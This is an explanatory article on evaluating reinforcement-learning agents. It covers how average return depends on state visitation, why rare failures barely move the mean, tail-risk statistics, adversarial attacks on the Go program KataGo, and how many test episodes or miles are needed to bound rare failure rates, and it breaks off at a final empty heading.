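# Average return and coverage of rarely visited states in the evaluation of reinforcement-learning agents

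## What is average return, and how does it depend on the states an agent visits?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Researchers usually evaluate a trained agent by its average return, which is the total reward it collects in a run, averaged over many runs. The average return depends on where the agent spends its time, and this dependence can be written exactly in a few lines.

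At each step, a robot that carries parcels round an office building is in some state, a description of everything that affects what happens next, such as its position, its battery charge and whether the lift door is open. The robot then takes an action, such as rolling forward or calling the lift. The next state depends on the current state, the action and chance, because people walk through the corridors and lift arrival times vary. Each step also brings a reward, a number that the designers have chosen, perhaps +5 for a step spent handing over a parcel and −0.1 for a step spent on the way. The policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, by which the robot chooses an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting situation to an end, such as a shift of 100 steps, and the return is the sum of its rewards.

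Many definitions of return also discount later rewards. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, a reward t steps into the episode is multiplied by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, a parcel delivered after 100 steps is worth about 37% of one delivered at once. Discounting also keeps the sum finite for a robot that never stops working. Because chance affects every step, two episodes of the same policy can have different returns. The expected return is the mean over all the ways an episode could go, and the average return over test episodes is an estimate of it.

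### Return as a sum over states

The visitation distribution, often called the occupancy distribution, is the share of time a policy spends in each state, given the starting conditions and surroundings. Without discounting, this share is found by counting steps. If a shift lasts 100 steps and the robot spends an average of 20 of them in the lift, the lift's share is 0.2.

With discounting, early visits count for more. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, a work on robots that learn from a human supervisor's interventions, give the standard definition. For states alone it reads:

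d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = s)

Here Pr(Sₜ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t, and the sum runs over all steps from t = 0 onwards. An episode that has ended is treated as staying forever in a final state with no reward. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the discounted visits to all states together have the same total. Multiplying by (1 − γ) therefore turns the visits into shares that sum to one.

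The link to expected return, written J, now takes three lines. Suppose for simplicity that the reward r(s) depends only on the state.

J = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛ Pr(Sₜ = s) r(s)

J = Σₛ r(s) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(Sₜ = s)

J = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₛ d(s) r(s)

The first line sums rewards over time steps, the second groups the same terms by state, and the third substitutes the definition of d(s). Expected return is therefore the visitation-weighted sum of rewards, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). For undiscounted episodes of fixed length, the multiplier is the number of steps. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the same identity for state-action pairs, which covers rewards that depend on both state and action.

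*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (2024) shows that the identity also holds for a single run. Replacing the probabilities with that run's discounted visits to each state makes the weighted sum equal the run's return. The weighting by time therefore does not come from averaging over episodes.

Discounted shares differ somewhat from the shares of time an agent actually spends in each state. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes them as a slightly "warped" form of actual visit counts, and more warped the smaller γ is. The difference can be small. In a two-state machine-replacement problem in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the machine spends 66.67% of its time in the first state over the long run under the best policy, but that state's discounted share is 68.97% because the machine starts there.

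The derivation does not depend on how the policy was produced. A policy has a visitation distribution whether it was learned from reward, copied from human drivers, or made by combining a neural network with hand-written rules, provided it stays fixed while it runs. The identity therefore holds for the many deployed robots and vehicles that were built only partly with reinforcement learning.

As a numerical example of this weighting, suppose the delivery robot has just four states: the corridor, the lift, the delivery desk, and the top of an open staircase. The designers do not want the robot at the top of the staircase, so they have set a penalty of 200 there. A shift lasts 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted.

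| State | Share of steps | Reward per step | Contribution to the return of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.6999 | −0.1 | −6.999 |
| Lift | 0.2000 | −0.1 | −2.000 |
| Delivery desk | 0.1000 | +5 | +50.000 |
| Stairhead | 0.0001 | −200 | −2.000 |
| Total | 1.0000 | | 39.001 |

A state's contribution to the expected return is its visitation times its reward. The lift and the stairhead each lower the expected return by two points, because the robot is in the lift 2,000 times as often but the penalty at the stairhead is 2,000 times as large. Doubling the stairhead penalty to 400 would lower the expected return by another two points, while cutting the desk reward by a tenth would lower it by five. If the stairhead had the same reward as the corridor, −0.1, it would lower the expected return by only a thousandth of a point.

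A state that the agent never visits has no influence on average return. The blog post *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a policy can be reconstructed from its state–action visitation, except in states it never visits. Two policies that differ only in such states have the same visitation distribution, so they have the same expected return.

### Three ways for a state to be rare

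A rarely visited state, also called a low-visitation state, has very low probability under the visitation distribution. Researchers choose the threshold to suit their purpose. States can be rarely visited for different reasons.

Some states are rare because the environment seldom produces them. For example, a burst pipe might flood the robot's corridor once in ten years, whatever the robot does. Other states are rare because the agent's policy seldom leads to them. The robot could easily reach the stairhead from the corridor on any shift, but it spends only one step there in a hundred shifts because its policy takes it another way. Some states cannot occur at all. The robot's software may have a code for "on the roof", but no policy can reach the roof if no lift or ramp leads there.

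Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished the first two cases as environment-driven and agent-driven unevenness of experience. They also suspected that the two interact. If the environment rewards one goal more often than the others, the agent may come to pursue that goal consistently and so encounter the others even less.

We can tell the cases apart by considering the policy most likely to reach the state and how likely it is to succeed. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a theoretical paper on exploring before any reward is specified, calls a state δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. In its five-state example, the agent picks one of two actions in the first state and moves to another state, where it stays. One state can never be reached,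 and another can be reached with probability at most one in a million, so both are insignificant for δ = 1 in 100,000.

In the robot example, the roof has a maximum share of zero, so the robot cannot reach it. The flood has a tiny maximum share, so it is rare because of the environment. The top of the stairs has a large maximum share but a tiny share under the current policy, which indicates that the policy avoids it. In real cases, both causes can apply, since a policy may avoid a place that the environment also makes hard to reach.

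*Improved Sample Complexity for Incremental Autonomous Exploration in MDPs* (2020) explains that a state is "reachable", in the usual sense, if some policy has a non-zero chance of eventually getting there. The paper calls a state "controllable" only if the agent can navigate to it reliably. The stairhead is both reachable and controllable, while the flooded corridor is only reachable.

Theorists sometimes go further and set aside the states that are hardest to reach. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025) recounts a division in which a state is "ignorable" if even the best policy for reaching it succeeds with probability below ε/(SH²). Here S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is the loss of expected return that the designer will accept. With 1,000 states, 100 steps and a tolerance of one point, the threshold is one in ten million. The total expected loss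 from ignoring these states cannot exceed ε, because there are at most S of them at each of H steps, and going wrong in one loses at most H points. This bound assumes rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, as *Reward-Free Exploration* does. With a possible penalty of 200, the threshold would have to shrink in proportion.

These definitions take a maximum over all policies, so they describe the environment. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) instead calls a combination of state, action and step significant if one particular policy visits it with probability above a threshold ω. Under this definition, a state can become rare even if the building stays the same. Suppose the designers want to reduce queues at the lift, so they raise the penalty for a step there from 0.1 to 1 and retrain the robot. The new policy might take a ramp through the loading bay instead.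 The robot might then spend a fifth of its time in the bay, which it used to enter once a month, and rarely visit the lift. A list of rare states made for the old policy would no longer be accurate.

### How researchers estimate and report the average

For a neural-network policy in a realistic environment, the transition probabilities are generally unknown and there are too many states to list, so researchers estimate average return from sampled episodes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a procedure in which testers freeze the policy, turn off exploration unless they are studying random behaviour itself, run several episodes for each scenario and random seed, and compute a confidence interval from the logs.

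Agents are trained with several seeds because training also involves chance. A seed fixes the random numbers in a run, such as those used to set the network's initial weights, and the same training setup can produce quite different policies with different seeds. According to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), standard practice is to report a mean and standard deviation over 5 to 20 seeds. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, averages undiscounted episode returns within each training run and then across ten runs. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses three seeds, with 100 episodes at each evaluation, and averages the last 25 evaluations, so its main reported mean for each method covers 7,500 episodes.

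Running more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the mean. In *CRAX* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval shrank from about 90% of the mean score at two seeds to 40% at three and 22% at five. The interval describes uncertainty about the mean, and individual scores can lie far from it. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) gives an example from MountainCar, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Each training run either solved the task, scoring about −130, or failed, scoring exactly −200. The same training program averaged −178.6 over three seeds and −144.9 over ten, and no run scored near either average.

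Some benchmarks report other measures alongside the return. *PowerZooJax* (2026), which simulates power systems, runs 10 to 50 test episodes for each of five seeds. It reports mean return, operating cost, and how often the grid overheats or goes outside its voltage limits.

### Test distribution and deployment distribution

Average return depends on the situations it is averaged over. The test distribution is how often each situation occurs in the tests, and the deployment distribution is how often each occurs in use. A policy has a separate visitation distribution under each of these, and therefore a separate expected return.

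Suppose the four-state table describes the robot in its test building, and the customer's building has a slower lift. In the customer's building, the robot spends 40% of its steps in the lift, 53.99% in the corridor, 6% at the desk and the same 0.01% at the stairhead. The expected return of a shift falls from 39.0 to 18.6, even though the policy and the rewards are unchanged.

Researchers often test agents on the same distribution they trained them on. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) observes that researchers using video-game benchmarks have largely settled on one aggregate score over games and seeds, and that they now less often tune an algorithm on one set of games and evaluate it on another.

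Chan and colleagues showed in 2022 how much the choice can matter. They trained an agent in a simulated playroom with 50 kinds of object, some far more common than others. In their lifting task, the probability of drawing an object was proportional to 1 over the cube of its frequency rank, so on the first draw of an episode the most common object came up about 83% of the time and the ten rarest together about once in 11,000 times. An agent in this playroom looked almost perfect under the training frequencies, but it behaved correctly less than 60% of the time when it met any of the ten rarest objects. Chan and colleagues therefore also tested their agents with all objects equally likely and with only the rarest fifth. *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments* (2025) later used two of their three environments and added a third of its own.

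Equal weighting is itself a choice of distribution. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* weights states and actions uniformly in its mathematics, and one of its authors granted in the discussion under it that a uniform distribution is probably far from anything that would occur in practice. A mean under equal weights still describes how a policy does across the listed situations, but it estimates the return in deployment only if those situations are equally common there.

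## Why can an agent with a high average return still be unsafe?

An agent with a high average return can still be unsafe because the average weights each state by how often the agent visits it, so a rare failure barely lowers the average. The average can also mislead when the reward penalizes harm too little, when the agent encounters a dangerous situation more often in deployment than in testing, or when a single failure permanently puts the agent out of service.

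### Two policies and a rare crash

Suppose policy A earns 100 points in almost every episode, but in 1 episode in 10,000 it crashes and scores −1,000. Policy B always earns 99 and never crashes. The expected return of A is

0.9999 × 100 + 0.0001 × (−1,000) = 99.89

so A ranks above B by 0.89 points. An episode with a crash scores 1,100 points less than an ordinary one, yet the possibility of a crash lowers A's expected return by only 0.11.

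The ranking depends on how bad a crash is and how often it happens. If p is the probability of a crash and a crash scores −C, the expected return of A is 100 − p(100 + C). This is higher than B's 99 as long as

p × (100 + C) < 1

If the crash probability p is 1 in 10,000 episodes, A ranks first until the crash cost C exceeds 9,900 points. If C is 1,000 points, A ranks first until p exceeds 1 in 1,100, about nine times the original rate. Smaller changes in p and C together can also reverse the ranking. If crashes become three times as frequent, B ranks first once a crash costs more than about 3,230 points.

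### Rewards that underprice harm

The designers chose the penalty of 1,000 points, and they may have chosen badly. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, describes the simplest kind of safety reward as a fixed collision penalty that the designer sets by hand. Some designers instead make the penalty grow with the car's speed at impact or with the damage. The review points out that these formulas all penalise only collisions. A car that misses a cyclist by a few centimetres therefore gets the same safety score as one that leaves plenty of room. The review also found no existing safety standard for road vehicles that defines safety in a form designers could use in a reward.

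One way to check whether a crash penalty is large enough is to calculate the crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) estimated this rate, in kilometres driven per collision, for a set of published driving rewards. Even under the most risk-averse of them, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would score at least as well as staying parked. The same check on policy A gives a similarly strange result. If staying parked earns nothing and the crash penalty is 1,000, driving scores higher even for a policy that crashes in one episode out of twelve.

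One argument for small crash penalties during training is that a heavy penalty could teach a car that still drives badly not to drive at all, so it would gather no experience. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* replies that, on this argument, the right penalty depends on how well the car currently drives, so designers would generally need to raise it as the car improves. A penalty that suits the start of training may therefore be far too small for judging the finished policy. Testers can avoid this by scoring the policy with a different reward from the one used to train it. They still have to decide how large the crash penalty should be, even if the car runs partly on hand-written rules, because the penalty is part of the scoring.

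### Deployment can visit a dangerous state more often

Even if the penalty for a crash is set correctly, a crash rate of 1 in 10,000 applies only to the conditions in which policy A was tested. Suppose A crashes whenever a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and this happens in 1 test episode in 10,000. In a city with more street parking, it might happen in 1 episode in 1,000. A's expected return there is 98.9, so B ranks first, although neither policy has changed. The tests would have given the right ranking only if this situation had come up about as often in testing as it does in deployment.

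Conditions can also change gradually after deployment. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical agents whose surroundings drift further from their training conditions with every episode. The first agent's performance never drops, the second gets slowly worse, and the third starts highest and ends lowest. All three have an average return of 10 over the whole period, so a tester who saw only the averages could not tell them apart.

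Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that testers deliberately change the agent's environment halfway through a test and measure the effect. If testers cannot control the change, they recommend forecasting each agent's future returns from the trend so far. The first method can only measure the effects of changes that someone has thought to apply, and the second works only if returns have already begun to fall.

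### Losses that end all later reward

Tests usually start every episode with a working agent, but in use a failure may be permanent. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but crosses a crowd, where someone wrecks the robot for good on average once in 100 trips. A safe route around the crowd takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip (0.99 × 90), compared with 80 for the safe route.

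The direct route looks better if the tester supplies a new robot for every trip. But a single robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. On average, it makes 99 deliveries and earns 8,910 points before it is destroyed. A robot on the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning points.

Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic if the long-run average reward of one agent equals the average over many agents at a single time step. The reward process on the direct route is not ergodic, because many robots average 89 points on their first trip, while the long-run average of any one robot is almost certainly zero.

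The problem is partly due to where the tester ends the episode. If an episode covers 500 trips, the direct route has an expected return of about 8,850 points and the safe route has 40,000, so expected return correctly ranks the safe route higher. Discounting can reverse this ranking. If the discount factor is below about 0.92 per trip, the direct route ranks higher however long the episode lasts, because the later deliveries that a destroyed robot misses are given too little weight.

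If a crash permanently ends the vehicle's service, policy A has a higher expected total than policy B only when the vehicle is due to retire within about 180 episodes. With more episodes left, the expected loss of future return outweighs A's extra point per episode, even though the penalty for the crash itself is still only 1,000.

Longer episodes do not always solve the problem. In another example from Baumann and colleagues, an agent starts with 100 points and stakes everything on repeated coin tosses. Heads adds 50% to its total and tails removes 40%, so the expected total grows by 5% per toss. After two tosses, the four equally likely totals are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but only one of the four is above 100. One head and one tail multiply the total by 0.9, so almost every agent drifts towards zero over time, while a few agents with very large totals keep the mean rising.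 Baumann and colleagues review methods that train agents on long-run growth instead, and agents trained this way learn to win the coin game. So far, researchers have tried these methods only in fairly simple environments.

### When is expected return a good criterion?

There is a strong case for using expected return when the reward penalises harm correctly, the tests match deployment, and the operator can replace whatever a crash destroys. Expected return is then very close to what a large fleet will earn per episode. Over a million episodes, a fleet running policy A would have about 100 crashes and earn 99.89 million points after crash penalties, while a fleet running policy B would earn 99 million. Choosing B would give up 890,000 points, and it is hard to see why an operator should do that if the 1,000-point penalty reflects the full harm of a crash.

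The mathematics also supports this defence under some conditions. Baumann and colleagues prove that one agent's long-run average matches the average over many agents if there are finitely many states, the policy and environment stay fixed, and the agent always ends up in the same group of recurring states without being locked into a regular cycle. A destroyed robot that nobody replaces ends up in a group with only one state, where it earns nothing. Replacing the robot returns the agent to the working states, and the replacement cost then counts as part of the loss from the crash.

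I think this defence correctly identifies what to measure when its conditions hold. It shows that a rare bad outcome does not by itself make A the wrong choice. But the conditions are hard to meet. Someone has to assign a numerical value to an injury, and even if the total is correct, it lets gains for customers offset harm to a passer-by who receives none of them. The operator also has to know how often each situation will occur in use.

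Even when the conditions hold, the expected return is hard to estimate. About nine in ten batches of 1,000 test episodes contain no crash, and A's average is then exactly 100. If the batch contains one crash, the average is 98.9, which is below B's score. No batch of this size can produce an average near the true value of 99.89, so which policy ranks first depends on whether a crash happens to occur during testing.

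### What other statistics detect

Researchers have proposed several statistics that are more sensitive to rare failures than the mean. The comparison below uses them to evaluate policies A and B, assuming that a crash lasts one time step and has a safety cost of 1.

| Statistic | Policy A | Policy B | Policy A if no test episode crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 99.89 | 99 | 100 |
| Standard deviation of return | 11 | 0 | 0 |
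| Mean of the worst 1% of returns | 89 | 99 | 100 |
| Expected safety cost per episode | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| Longest run of unsafe steps | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The standard deviation measures the spread of returns. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, point out that infinitely many distributions of returns can have the same mean, some much more consistent than others. They recommend ranking policies by a lower confidence bound. This is usually the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, with the multiple chosen by the user according to how much consistency matters. For policies A and B, a multiple of just 0.1 is enough to put B first. One weakness is that the standard deviation treats unusually good episodes the same as unusually bad ones.

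Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst few per cent of outcomes. In the worst 1% of A's episodes, one in a hundred is a crash, so the mean is 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 89. B ranks first by CVaR if the tester uses the worst 11% of episodes or fewer. If the tester uses the worst 20%, crashes make up a small enough share of those episodes that A ranks first again.

Expected safety cost measures harm separately from reward. In the standard framework, a constrained Markov decision process, each unsafe event has a cost, and the expected total cost must stay below a limit. A policy that exceeds the limit fails however much reward it earns, so designers don't have to decide how many deliveries are worth one crash. However, like average return, expected cost weights each state by how often the policy visits it. Policy A's expected cost is 0.0001 per episode, so it passes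 any limit above that.

The total cost also doesn't show whether unsafe steps are consecutive or spread out. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) compares two paths through a simple simulated world with a forbidden zone, where each step inside the zone costs 1. The paths have similar total costs, but one spends 8 steps in a row inside the zone and the other never more than 3. The paper therefore proposes a measure that divides each episode's longest run of consecutive unsafe steps by the episode's length, takes the worst value in each batch of episodes, and averages these values over batches. The measure is intended to assess how safely an agent explores during training, where a long stay in the forbidden zone may do more harm than several brief ones. It is less useful for a sudden crash, which may involve only one unsafe step.

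All of these statistics come from the same test logs, so none of them can reveal a failure in a state that the tests never reached. Suppose two policies act identically in every state that the tests reached, but in one other state the first brakes and the second drives off a bridge. With the same random numbers, both policies produce the same logs, and therefore the same means, spreads, worst percentages, safety costs and unsafe runs. In discussing earlier reliability measures, Fujimoto and colleagues make the related argument that variability across ordinary runs of a trained policy is unlikely to show how it performs after a large change in its environment.

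### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

The board game Go provides good evidence that an agent can perform very well on average and still fail seriously. It also avoids some of the complications above, because each game ends in a win or a loss, so nobody has to estimate how severe a harm is, and a program that loses one game can start the next undamaged. The remaining complication is how often the program meets positions it handles badly.

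In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo combines a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning on games against itself, with a search that looks ahead before each move. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its own look-ahead, it could query KataGo's network for KataGo's likely moves, but it had no access to the network's weights.

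The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by leading it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. They repeated the training against the protected version and got a second attacker that used a different method. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

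This second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million steps per move, which would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacker was a poor Go player in general, and human amateurs could beat it. KataGo's own estimates gave little warning of a loss, typically putting its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game, sometimes until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server.

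The attacker steers each game towards the weakness, so these win rates don't measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary play. Go enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, apparently without exposing either weakness. Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either one before.

In the discussion under the blog post *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer linked the second weakness to rare states, explaining that rings of this kind seldom appear when KataGo plays itself, so the network has too little data to learn them well. The first attempt at a defence fits this explanation. From December 2022, the developer started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the updated network, even when KataGo used only 32 search steps per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the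 attacker further, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three kinds of defence. The first was KataGo's own continued and expanded training on ring positions. For the second, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network does. This program also learned from games against itself. The table shows how newly trained or retrained attackers did against each defence.

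| Defence | Attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, final attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
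| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo gave away two stones to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo's developer reported that the exact form of this rule matters in fewer than 0.1% of positions, and that changing it did not change the network's predictions in the attack positions. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games and usually harmless. This suggests that a state can resemble common ones but still be rare because of one important detail.

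The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board* also reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. Tseng and colleagues found it fairly easy to defend against any one fixed attack, but new variants kept working. KataGo's developer suggested that this is because rings can differ in size, in the stones inside them and in how they connect to the groups around them, which creates an enormous number of cases, and each attacker finds only one or two.

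Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported a more successful defence in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, though they tested it less severely. Their network alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 openings that already contained a ring and played each one 30 times against the original ring attacker. Their network lost 23.91% of the games, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. Both networks had learned from a million human games rather than by reinforcement learning, so the weakness is not limited to programs that learn by playing themselves. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network, and earlier defences had also looked much better until new attackers were trained against them.

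*When Actions Disappear* (2026) found related weaknesses in agents that had learned poker variants and other smaller games by self-play. The paper trained an adversary to take away some of the agents' actions. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over removing actions at random grew from 2.2 times in a version with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. The paper recommends protecting an agent's options at the decision points it reaches most often. An agent can therefore be vulnerable even at a decision it faces often, if it has only faced that decision with all its usual actions available.

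## How many ordinary tests does it take to see a rare failure?

To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in N episodes, a tester needs about 3N ordinary tests with no failures. Measuring the failure rate accurately takes far more tests. Ordinary testing, also called Monte Carlo testing, runs the agent on situations drawn at their natural frequency. The calculation uses only passes and failures, so it applies equally to a learned policy, hand-written rules or a mixture of the two.

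### What a clean record can show

Suppose each test independently ends in failure with an unknown probability p. The chance that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n passes, a tester can reject, at 95% confidence, every value of p that would have given such a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so this upper bound is close to 3/n. The bound is 5.8% after 50 clean trials and 0.15% after 2,000. Policy A in the previous section crashed once in 10,000 episodes, and it takes about 30,000 clean episodes to show that a policy's crash rate is below that level.

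Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that it takes at least 1/ε episodes to show that an agent's failure rate is below ε. Even 1/ε episodes without a failure give only 63% confidence. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid trained by reinforcement learning for 300,000 episodes, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Showing with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below that level would take about 330,000 episodes without a fall, more than the agent's training took.

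A good policy can also fail this kind of test by bad luck. A policy that crashes on average once in 100,000 episodes has about a 26% chance of crashing at least once in 30,000. After a crash, the tester can still reach the same bound by running more episodes, about 47,000 in total if there is one crash and 63,000 if there are two.

The zero-failure bound gives only an upper limit on p. The observed failure rate estimates p itself, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is small, the relative error is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, or 100/p tests, which is a million episodes for policy A.

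### RAND's mileage calculation

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car causes no deaths in testing, the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

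A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive if deaths did occur. Estimating the rate to within 20%, with a 95% confidence interval, takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur in 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would take about 400 years to drive. The table gives their results for deaths and for more common events.

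| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

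The last row allows a 20% chance of missing the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, demonstrating the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

These figures assume that every mile carries the same risk, that miles are independent, and that neither the car nor the conditions change during the test. They also treat the human rate as exactly known, although it is an estimate from one year and had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. Allowing for this uncertainty would raise the number of miles needed. A weaker claim, such as that the cars are at most slightly worse than human drivers, could require fewer miles.

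Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test driving alone that self-driving cars are safe, as measured by deaths and injuries. Their argument is much weaker for crashes, because a few million miles without one would be enough to support the simplest claim, that the car crashes no more often than human drivers do. But a low crash rate bounds the death rate only if the tester also knows what fraction of the car's crashes are fatal, and that fraction may differ from the one for human drivers.

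### The curse of rarity

A policy's failure rate becomes harder to measure as failures become rarer. If developers halve the rate, testers need twice as many episodes to estimate it with the same relative precision. Learning also slows, because the agent has fewer failures to learn from.

Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. The curse of rarity means that most of the data contains almost no information about the events of interest, however much data there is. The paper distinguishes it from the better-known curse of dimensionality, which also affects driving and means that the number of possible situations grows so fast with the number of variables that any data set covers them thinly.

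Liu and Feng also analysed the effect on training. Training changes a neural network's weights along a gradient, the direction in which a small change most improves the objective. This gradient is estimated by averaging over samples. Suppose only a fraction ρ of samples are safety-critical, and the contributions of all the others average out to zero. Setting those contributions to zero would then remove their noise without changing the average gradient. Liu and Feng prove that the ordinary estimate has at least 1/ρ times the variance of this filtered one, which is at least a million times the variance if one sample in a million is critical.

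The proof assumes that ordinary samples are as noisy as critical ones, which is most plausible early in training, when the network's weights are still close to random. If ordinary driving later produces only small gradients, the penalty is smaller. Filtering is also difficult because the critical set has to include near misses as well as crashes, so that the network can learn which actions prevented harm.

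### When a safer policy makes its own danger estimate worse

Many safe reinforcement-learning methods train a second function to estimate how close each state is to a violation, such as hitting an obstacle. The policy uses this estimate to avoid violations. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove that the bound on this estimate's error grows as the policy becomes safer and violations become scarcer in the data.

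Their main example scores a state by the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is the discount factor. The score is close to 1 when a violation is imminent and close to 0 when it is far away. If the learner estimates the score from K sample runs, the expected relative error is at most

|ln γ| σ/√K + (ln γ)² σ²/γ^μ

Here μ is the mean of N and σ is its standard deviation. With γ = 0.99 and K = 100, a state with μ = 50 and σ = 20 has an error bound of about 9%. If a safer policy raises these to μ = 200 and σ = 80, the bound rises to about 490%.

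Yang and colleagues show that a safer policy has a larger σ when the state is far from a violation, a violation still happens eventually, and each step is at least as likely as not to bring the agent closer to one. The theorem therefore does not cover a policy that avoids violations forever. They also assume limits on how far the agent can move in one step and how strongly the early and late parts of a run are correlated. The theorem concerns an upper bound on the error, and the actual error can be much smaller. The second term in the formula does not shrink as K grows, whereas the error of an average over independent runs does.

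The experiments give some evidence that the effect matters in practice. Yang and colleagues trained agents in 14 simulated tasks, and without a remedy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored samples in nearly all of them. Their remedy was to add a second policy, trained to produce violations while staying close to the main one, and to reweight its data to correct for the difference. This produced about ten times as many violating samples in most tasks, and the danger estimates were more accurate in the four tasks for which the paper shows errors. The second policy also changed the states in the training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having more violations. The remedy is meant for training in simulators, where extra collisions do no damage.

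### Comparing two reliable policies

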